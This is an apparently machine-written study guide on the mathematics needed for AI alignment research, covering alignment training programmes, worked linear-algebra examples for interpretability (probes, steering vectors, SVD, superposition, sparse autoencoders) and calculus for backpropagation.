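# Mathematics for AI Alignment Self-Study: How Much Is Needed and How to Learn It

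## Kinds of alignment work and the mathematics their training programmes ask for

AI alignment is research into how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, but a system can score well while pursuing something nobody wanted. Most alignment research involves some mathematics, so people teaching themselves the subject have to decide how much linear algebra, calculus, probability and optimization to learn, and how well.

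How much mathematics an alignment researcher needs depends on the work they want to do. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in a review written when it counted only about 300 people in the field, described a spectrum from empirical to theoretical research. Empirical researchers experiment with current systems and spend much of their day programming. Theoretical researchers often reason about systems that do not exist yet, and many spend their time proving theorems or building formal frameworks. The review's general advice, that mathematics matters much less than programming and practical machine learning, fits empirical work better than theoretical work.

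### Six kinds of work

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A typical question is which parts of a language model make it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John", and how they do it.

Researchers who work on training try to make models behave better. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model that developers have fitted to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Evaluators give a trained model questions and tasks, count its successes, and then have to judge whether a difference such as 75 correct answers out of 100 versus 70 could be due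 to chance.

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when and how fast a learner generalizes from data. One branch, singular learning theory, covers models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions of agency, goals and rational choice. They study, for instance, which preferences amount to maximizing the expected value of some quantity. The theory of debate addresses the worry that people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Researchers use computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out which questions the judge can settle correctly.

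### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input is a vector, here meaning a list of numbers. A layer multiplies the vector x by a matrix W (a rectangular table of parameters), adds a vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation, which is the input to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can, because applying two matrices in succession has the same effect as applying a single matrix.

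A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while the other layers work on each position separately, as described above. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

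Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the correct token in the example is the second one, it contributes −ln 0.245, or about 1.41, to this average. It would contribute 0 if the model had given it probability 1. The training software then computes the gradient, which is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives with respect to the parameters. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so the software moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this over a very large amount of text.

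Linear algebra describes the vectors in this account and what matrices do to them. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Probability explains what the model's outputs and loss mean, and how far to trust a result from a limited sample. Optimization covers how to choose steps that lower the loss and where those steps end up.

### Using, deriving and proving

A person can know a mathematical result at three levels: using it, deriving it, and proving new results of that kind. For example, two people who both "know the chain rule", which gives the derivative of one function applied to the output of another, may be able to do quite different things with it.

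A model with a single parameter w might predict wx for an input x, with its squared error from the target y, L = (wx − y)², as the loss. If x = 2, y = 5 and w = 3, the prediction is 6 and the loss is 1.

Using a result means applying it and interpreting the output. PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, applies the chain rule automatically, and one command returns dL/dw = 4. A person at this level can tell that raising w by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04, so training should lower w. Imperial College London's *Course prerequisites* for an introductory machine learning course sets a similar standard. Students should know what differentiation and integration mean, but they will not have to derive any proofs.

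Deriving means reaching the result by hand and being able to adapt it. If u = wx − y, then L = u², so dL/du = 2u and du/dw = x. The chain rule multiplies the two to give dL/dw = 2ux, which is 4 when u = 1 and x = 2. Adapting the result means finding the new derivative when the problem changes. If the loss gains a penalty λw² to keep w small, the derivative gains a term 2λw. If the model has a second parameter v and predicts vwx, the derivative with respect to w gains a factor of v. Backpropagation, which PyTorch runs, repeats this multiplication backwards through every layer.

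A proof starts from an exact statement. For the chain rule, the statement is that if g is differentiable at a, and f is differentiable at b = g(a), then f(g(x)) is differentiable at a, with derivative f′(b)g′(a). The obvious proof divides the change in f by the change in g, multiplies by the change in g over the change in x, and takes limits. It fails when g does not change over some small steps, because it then divides by zero. The usual fix is to define φ(k) = (f(b + k) − f(b))/k for k ≠ 0, and φ(0) = f′(b). This function is continuous at 0, and f(b + k) − f(b) = φ(k)k for every k. Now let k = g(a + h) − g(a) and divide by h, so that the right-hand side becomes φ(k)(k/h). As h tends to 0, so does k, so φ(k) tends to f′(b). Since k/h tends to g′(a), the derivative is f′(b)g′(a).

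A researcher who works at this level builds arguments like the proof of the chain rule, but for statements that nobody has proved yet, and has to notice when a condition fails. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero has a corner at zero and no derivative there, so the chain rule does not cover that point. PyTorch uses 0 as the derivative there, and training continues. The levels also apply topic by topic, so a person may prove theorems in probability and only use optimization.

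### What the programmes ask for

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London for about 30 people. Its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026. After an optional week on the basics of deep learning, participants spend a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, then finish with a project. The organizers look for people who code well in Python and have "some knowledge" of linear algebra, calculus and probability. A few weeks before the start, they send out reading and exercises on PyTorch, einops (a library for rearranging arrays of numbers) and some linear algebra. This preparation should take about eight hours, which is enough time to revise linear algebra but too little to learn it from scratch. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an interview, but there is no separate mathematics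 test.

Applicants have to judge for themselves how much "some knowledge" means. HDU CS Wiki, a Chinese student site with a study list for the ARENA exercises, marks a few topics as ones to know very well, including matrix multiplication, rank (the number of independent directions in a matrix's output) and the basis (a set of vectors that combine in exactly one way to give any vector in the space). It treats eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches or flips, as optional. The students adapted the list themselves, so it is weak evidence of what ARENA's staff expect, though the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also includes the basis, as the first concept on his list, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*.

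Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a four-week course, the Iliad Intensive, and describes it as having "more math and less coding" than ARENA. The plan for the first round, in April 2026, had 20 modules, one for each working day, in five clusters:

| Cluster | Modules | Among the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | the alignment problem, current practice, the state of the field |
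| Learning | 5 | deep learning, singular learning theory, tracing behaviour to training data |
| Interpretability | 4 | machine learning engineering, mechanistic interpretability, abstractions |
| Agency | 5 | reinforcement learning, idealized agents, agent foundations |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | debate, hidden messages and backdoors, worst-case guarantees |

The materials Iliad later released differ a little, with 19 taught modules and one on prerequisites. The prerequisites module lists deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science, and Iliad adds that general mathematical maturity is very valuable. The list includes everything on ARENA's and is about twice as long.

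Iliad also selects differently. Iliad's *Announcement* of the first rounds gave the criterion as technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), the call for the year's later programmes, changed it to "estimated mathematical strength". According to a comment from a prospective applicant, the form asks about difficult mathematical concepts the person has met. The organizers say that the expertise they want typically comes with a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. However, the April round took 16 of 40 applicants. Someone with two university courses in calculus, one in probability, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis asked whether that was enough, and Iliad replied that it probably would have been in April.

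A narrower example is the six-week online course in learning theory that Gergely and Kōshin, of ALTER and Monastic Academy, announced for March and April 2025. It was to take four hours a week, half of them spent on problem sets. They expected the proficiency of a university mathematics major but did not require the degree, and asked for "mathematical dexterity (not domain knowledge)". The course would build most of its topics from first principles, so applicants did not need to know the subject already, but they did need to follow definitions and proofs quickly. They had to submit written solutions to two entry problems, one fairly straightforward and one hard. This is the only one of the four programmes whose published procedure tests mathematics directly.

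The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a graduate course with no formal prerequisites, only optional pre-reading. Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches it from September to December 2026, and it is open to 60 students. The course draws on probability and statistics, learning theory, geometry, optimization, game theory and logic, and the grade depends on a final project that should aim at a new contribution to the field. The institute leaves students to judge whether they can follow the course, which graduate students can usually do, so the lack of prerequisites is not a sign that a beginner would find the lectures easy.

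### What an entry requirement can show

Entry requirements like these suggest what organizers expect people to be able to follow from the first day. They put a rough ceiling on the mathematics in the taught material, since a course that regularly admitted people who could not do the exercises would presumably change the exercises or the admissions. If ARENA can teach a week of interpretability to people with some linear algebra, that week's exercises probably do not require much more. This reasoning does not extend to the research that participants do afterwards, and many of the people admitted may know far more than the minimum.

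Entry requirements depend on demand and teaching convenience as well as the mathematics of the field. Iliad reports that applications per round grew tenfold between April and September 2026, which would mean around 400 based on April's figure, and that it can now both enlarge its classes and raise its admission standard. Gergely and Kōshin chose their entry problems partly to get a class of fairly even ability and to set the difficulty of the lectures. Programmes also reuse some wording from earlier rounds. ARENA's sentence about mathematics, for example, already appeared in the call for its seventh round.

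Selectors may also value mathematical strength as a sign of general ability, whatever the later work involves. None of the four programmes has published figures on which mathematical results its alumni use, or how deeply. A self-taught learner would most like to know this before deciding how much to study first.

The mathematics required can vary even within a single course. For the Intensive's day on reinforcement learning, Iliad offers two streams, and students, who have all passed the same selection, choose between them that morning. The first follows ARENA's material and requires no proofs; students program standard algorithms for small grid worlds. In the second, they prove the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a situation to the value of the situations that can follow it, and then prove that some of the same algorithms converge.

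## Linear algebra for interpretability

Nanda wrote in September 2025 that linear algebra is by far the most valuable general mathematics to learn for mechanistic interpretability, and that newcomers need to think fluently in vectors and matrices. The structure of a transformer supports this advice, since its layers do much of their work by multiplying the residual stream by matrices and adding the results back. In GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model that many people practise on, the residual-stream vector has 768 entries. Most of the examples below use vectors with two entries so that readers can check them by hand, but the same rules apply.

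### Directions, probes and steering

You can also picture a vector as an arrow. The list (2, 1) is the arrow that goes two steps right and one step up. An activation with 768 entries is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the formulas for length and angle are the same as in two dimensions.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. It equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when they point in similar directions and zero when they are perpendicular. If one is a unit vector (a vector of length 1), the dot product measures how far the other extends in that direction.

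The dot product of the activation (2, 1) and the unit direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The part of the activation along the direction is therefore twice the direction, or (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the direction because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Splitting a vector like this is called projection. The squared lengths of the two parts, 4 and 1, add up to the squared length of the whole, 5, so the direction accounts for 80% of it. Interpretability papers often report such a percentage, averaged over many activations, as a share of variance.

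A linear probe is a dot product with a threshold. To test whether a model's activations distinguish French from English, a researcher collects activations from sentences in both languages and fits a direction that gives high dot products for French and low ones for English. If the direction were (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold 1.5, the activation (2, 1) would count as French, because its dot product with the direction is 2. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher can subtract the activation's component along the direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), and see whether the model's output changes.

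A steering vector changes how far an activation extends along a direction, instead of measuring it. For example, adding three times the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4). The activation's dot product with the direction rises from 2 to 5, and the part perpendicular to the direction stays (0.8, −0.6).

Nanda suggests an exercise in which newcomers make a "happiness" steering vector. They get a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, run them through a model such as GPT-2 Small, and record the residual stream at a middle layer. The vector is the mean of the happy activations minus the mean of the sad ones. They add it to the residual stream while the model responds to other prompts, and ask another language model to rate how happy the responses seem. Adding the vector should raise the rating. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in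 common, such as being in English, but keeps accidental differences. If the happy prompts happened to be longer, the vector would partly encode length. Researchers use this method too. *SLAM* (2026), for example, builds its steering directions from differences between the mean activations of contrasting sets.

Probes and steering vectors rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines linear representation in terms of features, which are roughly the properties of the input that a network represents. In a linear representation, each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In a well-known example with word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly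 "queen". The hypothesis may not hold for every feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) develops the idea of features that take up several dimensions. The days of the week, for instance, might lie around a circle, which needs two dimensions.

### Matrices and bases

A matrix is a linear map. It turns one vector into another, possibly with a different number of entries, and the output for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their outputs. In a transformer, the unembedding matrix produces the token scores. It has one row per token, and each token's score is the dot product of its row with the last residual-stream vector. Because the map is linear and that vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, the score for a token such as "Mary" is also a sum, with one term for each component of the model. A researcher can calculate a component's contribution by taking the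 dot product of its output with the "Mary" row.

Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it, which complicates the analysis. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the rescaling part of this operation as a factor that varies from one input to the next, and merges the rest into the neighbouring matrices.

The entries of a vector are its coordinates in some basis. In the usual basis, (2, 1) means 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). In the basis of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same vector has coordinates 2 and −1. A change of basis replaces one set of coordinates with the other without changing the vector.

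Both of these bases are orthonormal, which means that their vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In an orthonormal basis, each coordinate of a vector is its dot product with the matching basis vector, but this doesn't work in other bases. Suppose that a model has a "soccer" direction (1, 0) and a "rugby" direction (0.6, 0.8), and that an activation contains 1 unit of soccer and 2 of rugby. The activation is then (2.2, 1.6). Its dot products with the two directions are 2.2 and 2.6, because the directions overlap and each dot product includes some of the other sport. Reading these numbers as amounts would wrongly suggest that there was nearly as much soccer as rugby. To find the correct amounts of soccer (s) and rugby (r), we have to solve two equations. The second entry gives 0.8r = 1.6, so r = 2, and the first gives s + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, so s = 1.

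Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. If R is a rotation, the stream now holds Rx instead of x. A matrix W that takes its input from the stream becomes WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the opposite rotation, and WRᵀRx is the same as Wx. The fifth entry of the residual stream therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of basis, and there is little point in asking what it represents.

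The choice of basis does matter in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately, because they apply a nonlinear function. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) can describe the same arrow in different bases, but replacing negative numbers with zero leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into (2, 0). It therefore makes sense to ask what a single entry, or neuron, responds to.

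### Rank and what an attention head cannot pass on

Each attention layer in GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, which work in parallel. One part of each head sets how much to take from each earlier position, and another sets what to take and where in the residual stream to put it.

A value matrix, V, compresses the 768 entries at each source position into 64 numbers. The head takes a weighted average of these numbers over the positions it attends to. An output matrix, O, then turns the 64 averages into 768 entries, which the head adds to the residual stream at the destination. Apart from the averaging, this amounts to multiplying by one 768-by-768 matrix, the product OV. This product is useful for analysis, but running a model with it would be wasteful because it has 589,824 entries, while V and O together have 98,304.

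The rank of OV, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most 64, because every output is a combination of the 64 columns of O. As a smaller example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1. It turns (x, y) into (x + 2y) times (1, 2), so all its outputs lie on one line. It also turns (2, −1) into zero. In the attention head, OV turns at least 768 − 64 = 704 independent directions into zero. If two source vectors differ only along those directions, the head produces the same output for both. If the direction for "plural" were one of the 704, this head could not carry the fact that a noun is plural to the position of the verb.

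Other heads may still carry the information about whether the noun is plural. The 12 heads of one layer could in principle cover every direction between them, since 12 × 64 = 768. Whether the noun is plural could also affect where the head attends, since that depends on separate query and key matrices. Their product also has rank at most 64.

A learner who computes the rank of an attention head's output-value matrix in GPT-2 Small may get 65 instead of 64. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) includes the biases, which are constant vectors that a layer adds after multiplying. It appends an entry that always equals 1 to the input, so that a single larger matrix can both multiply and add. This gives the output-value matrix one more row that need not depend on the others, so its maximum rank becomes 65, while the query-key matrix's stays at 64. A learner who knows the limit of 64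 but can't derive it would probably suspect a bug rather than see where the extra direction comes from.

### Eigenvectors and the singular value decomposition

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to look for heads that copy. They multiply OV by the matrices at both ends of the model, which gives a matrix whose entries are the effects of attending to each token on the score of every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect one by one. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, which is roughly what copying is. In a model with a single attention layer, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying by this measure.

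"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" warns that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. For example, with two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) and leaves (3, 2) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 1. Yet it turns the first token, (1, 0), into (−1, −2), which lowers that token's own score. This can happen because the two eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average.

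Most attention heads take information from one direction and put it in another. Eigenvectors describe this poorly, so the singular value decomposition (SVD) is a better tool. It factors any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. The SVD is often easier to think of as a sum of rank-one matrices. Each takes the dot product of the input with one unit vector, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and puts the result along another unit vector. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

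The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). These directions are perpendicular before and after, so the singular values are the scaling factors, 4 and 2. The unit vector along (1, 1) has entries 1/√2 and 1/√2, and 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2, so every entry of the rank-one matrix for the singular value 4 is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The rank-one matrix for the singular value 2 has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the two matrices add up to the original.

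Keeping only the larger piece, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), gives the best rank-one approximation to the matrix, meaning the one with the smallest error. The error is the other piece. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √4 = 2, the singular value left out. The squared entries of the original add up to 20 and those of the approximation to 16, so one direction out of two accounts for 80% of that total.

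The singular values here equal the eigenvalues only because the matrix is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues. The two-token matrix above has eigenvalues 2 and 1 but singular values of about 5.46 and 0.37, so it stretches some vectors by much more than its largest eigenvalue.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to the output-value matrices of attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each singular value has two unit vectors, one for the direction the head takes information from and one for the direction it adds to. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) finds the output directions of language-model heads in the same way, then multiplies them by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promote. For some specialized heads, these tokens belonged to a recognizable topic.

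Ahmad and colleagues used the SVD to look for separate functions inside a single head. One of their tasks was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They gave every singular direction a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. In the heads that earlier research had found to move the right name into place, only a small share of the directions mattered for the task, though some directions remained hard to interpret. They chose directions by their effect on the predictions rather than by singular value alone, which seems wise because the SVD minimizes the error in the matrix, and a direction with a small singular value may still matter a lot to the model's output.

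Papers use different notation, which makes them harder to compare. Elhage and colleagues write activations as columns and multiply from the left, while Ahmad and colleagues write them as rows and multiply from the right. This reverses the order of the value and output matrices. It also means that the left singular vectors are output directions in Elhage's convention but input directions in Ahmad's.

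### More features than dimensions

A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2) and C = (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0, and this error is called interference. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes it. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each seem to be present at half strength. If all three are present equally, they cancel and the activation is zero. The arrangement works well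 only if the features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent and they rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 numbers and recover them. A purely linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. A network that also replaced negative outputs with zero did the same when the features were usually present, but it stored more than 5 as the features became sparser. The researchers measured a feature's share of a dimension by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. If three features of length 1 point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, each has a share of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so together they fill two dimensions. The researchers were unsure how much of this geometry would appear in real networks.

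Readers who find the triangle too abstract can use McCormick's (2025) example, which stores a stereo's bass, volume and treble settings in two numbers. Interference is much weaker in higher dimensions. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that at most n features fit into n dimensions without interference, but high-dimensional spaces contain large sets of almost perpendicular vectors. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.036, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

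Interference also occurs in trained language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of each token or feature on each output. The largest effect of the token "IN" was to promote "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They attribute this to the model fitting too many connections into too few dimensions. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01.

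Researchers want to recover the features in an activation. In the triangle, this means finding strengths for A, B and C so that the scaled vectors add up to the activation. Because A + B + C = 0, adding the same number to all three strengths does not change the sum, so (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) all give the activation (1, 0). If no strength can be negative and as few as possible are nonzero, the only answer is (1, 0, 0). When A and B are both present, the same rule correctly gives (1, 1, 0), whereas the dot products gave 0.5 for each.

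A sparse autoencoder applies this idea when the directions aren't known in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the problem as h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, the columns of D are the feature directions, and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. D is called an overcomplete dictionary because it has more columns than h has entries. The autoencoder learns D from many activations. It computes z with one matrix multiplication, an added vector and a nonlinear function. Most older methods run a separate search for z for each activation, which takes too long for modern language models.

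Training usually minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty favours (1, 0, 0), with a sum of 1, over (2, 1, 1), with a sum of 4. It also makes the strengths too small. If the penalty is 0.2 times the sum, the strength a for A that minimizes (1 − a)² + 0.2a is 0.9 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes several designs that control sparsity in other ways, for example by allowing a fixed number of nonzero strengths per activation.

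The SVD cannot find these directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the SVD to a collection of activations after subtracting their mean. It finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, and they are all perpendicular. If A, B and C each occur alone and equally often, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary still needs checking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as the one true set of features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats it as a separate question whether the dictionary's entries match the features the model uses. One way to check is steering, in which a researcher adds a dictionary direction to the residual stream and sees whether the output changes as expected from the direction's label.

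### The linear algebra in one 2026 paper

Nanda and his co-author Jess Smith want people to understand the core concepts of linear algebra deeply and intuitively. These are the basis, change of basis, the idea that a vector space is a geometric object with no single correct basis, and the matrix as a linear map. Their bonus topics are the SVD, eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and orthonormal matrices, including why changing to an orthonormal basis is special. In September 2025, Nanda also advised newcomers to make sure they understand why the SVD works and how low-rank matrices differ from full-rank ones.

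One way to test the list is to see what a recent paper uses. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method for reading the words a model is disposed to say, now or later, from its intermediate layers. A small change to the residual stream at one layer causes a change at the last layer, and for small changes this relationship is approximately linear, so a matrix can describe it. They averaged that matrix over many positions in a thousand prompts, then multiplied it by the unembedding matrix. The result has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is a direction in the residual stream. Calculus supplies the entries of the averaged matrix, but nearly everything they do with it is linear algebra:

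| Concept | Use in the methods section | Nanda and Smith's list |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps and matrix products | replacing all later layers with one matrix | core |
| Change of basis | allowing for layers that represent the same thing differently | core |
| Span and overcomplete sets | explaining why an activation has no unique breakdown into token directions | only the basis |
| Dot product and cosine similarity | scoring an activation for one token | absent |
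| Sparse nonnegative combinations | finding the few token directions, usually 25 at most, that make up part of an activation | absent |
| Projection | removing one concept from an activation | absent |
| Pseudoinverse | swapping two concepts | absent |

The pseudoinverse is the most advanced item, but it does the same thing as solving the two equations for soccer and rugby. Given two overlapping directions, it finds the amounts of each that best account for an activation. In the example, it turns (2.2, 1.6) into 1 unit of soccer and 2 of rugby. Swapping the amounts gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). In a real model, the swap leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both directions unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the two directions inside the model, it answered "Rugby".

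They also needed to know how projection divides up a vector's squared length. They split the model's overall vector for a concept into a combination of at most 16 token directions and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, yet swapping concepts along it brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. To see why this is surprising, a reader needs to know what "share of variance" means geometrically.

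The methods section uses neither eigenvectors nor the SVD, so Nanda and Smith seem right to call these a bonus. They leave dot products and projections off their list, perhaps because they took them for granted, but a self-taught learner should add them. The math needed varies by paper. A reader can't follow *Beyond Components* without the SVD, while the study of the token "IN" relies mainly on matrix products.

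### Which level suffices

To work with probes, steering vectors and ready-made sparse autoencoders, a researcher only needs to be able to use linear algebra. The software does the arithmetic, and the researcher chooses the right operation and interprets the result. Even a new method may not require much more. In *JLence*, one programmer reconstructed Gurnee and colleagues' method from its description, in a few hundred lines of PyTorch, for models small enough to run on a Mac. The programmer checked the matrix against the effect of small changes to the activations, and the two agreed to within 1 or 2%. The code contains no proofs, although we can't tell from it how much mathematics the programmer knew.

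Researchers who modify methods should be able to derive a few results without looking them up: why the OV matrix has rank at most 64, why dot products give the wrong amounts when directions overlap, and how the SVD splits a matrix into rank-one pieces. Otherwise they can easily write code that runs but measures the wrong thing.

A standard first course spends many hours on calculations that this work seldom needs, such as computing determinants by hand, solving systems of equations by row reduction, and finding eigenvalues as the roots of a polynomial. The determinant is the factor by which a matrix scales volumes, and for interpretability it is usually enough to know that it is zero when the matrix loses a dimension, as OV does. It is worth doing a few two-by-two cases by hand to make the concepts concrete, but not worth becoming fast at four-by-four cases. Many first courses also leave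 out overcomplete sets and sparse combinations, which sparse autoencoders and Gurnee and colleagues' method depend on.

People who want guarantees that a method finds the right features need proofs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements. A central condition is that multiplying by the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. The triangle meets this condition perfectly for one feature at a time, but poorly for two. The strengths (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both have squared length 2, but the activations they produce have squared lengths 1 and 3. Anyone designing dictionaries with provable properties has to work with inequalities that bound this change in length, but people who only use a trained autoencoder can ignore them.

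## Calculus and optimization for training and data attribution

Researchers need calculus and optimization, as well as linear algebra, to understand how a trained network came to compute what it does or to change how it learns. In training, calculus gives the effect of a small change to each weight (one of the network's parameters), and optimization methods determine which changes to make. Software does the calculus almost perfectly, but people still have to make many of the choices in the optimization.

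### Derivatives with many inputs

A partial derivative is the rate at which a function changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For f = w²v, the partial derivative with respect to w is 2wv, and with respect to v it is w². At w = 3 and v = 2 these are 12 and 9, so the gradient is (12, 9). If w rises by 0.01 and v by 0.02, f rises by about 12 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.30, close to the actual increase of 0.301. This estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the change in (w, v). Among changes of the same length, the one in the gradient's direction has the largest dot product with it, so the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase.

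A function with several outputs has a gradient for each, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients. The Jacobian of a linear map is its matrix. The matrix that Gurnee and colleagues averaged over many prompts is a Jacobian. With several variables, the chain rule is a product of Jacobians, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. It describes curvature, or how each entry of the gradient changes as each input changes.

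### Backpropagation through two weights

The smallest network that shows how backpropagation works has two weights. It multiplies the input x by w, applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by v. Let x = 2, w = 0.5, v = 3 and the target be 5, and let the loss be half the squared error.

The forward pass computes the prediction. The first multiplication gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, ReLU leaves it at 1, and the prediction is 3 × 1 = 3. The error is 3 − 5 = −2, so the loss is ½ × 4 = 2.

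The backward pass starts from the loss:

| Derivative of the loss with respect to | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| the prediction | 3 − 5 | −2 |
| v | −2 × 1, the output of ReLU | −2 |
| the output of ReLU | −2 × 3, the weight v | −6 |
| the input of ReLU | −6 × 1, the slope of ReLU for positive numbers | −6 |
| w | −6 × 2, the input x | −12 |

Both weights have negative derivatives, so raising the weights lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent subtracts 0.01 times each derivative from its weight, which gives w = 0.62 and v = 3.02. The prediction rises to about 3.74 and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.79.

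If w had been −0.5, the input to ReLU would have been −1 and its output 0. The slope of ReLU is zero there, so both derivatives would be zero and the network would learn nothing from this example, even though the prediction would be 0 and the loss 12.5. Someone who has worked through the table can recognise this problem when a real network stops learning.

Backpropagation reuses the results from later layers, as the table reuses −2 and −6. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that computing the whole gradient this way often takes about 4 to 5 times as much computation as computing the loss once, however many weights there are. Estimating the gradient by changing each weight slightly and running the network again would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the software has to store numbers from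 the forward pass, such as the 1 that came out of ReLU, until the backward pass uses them.

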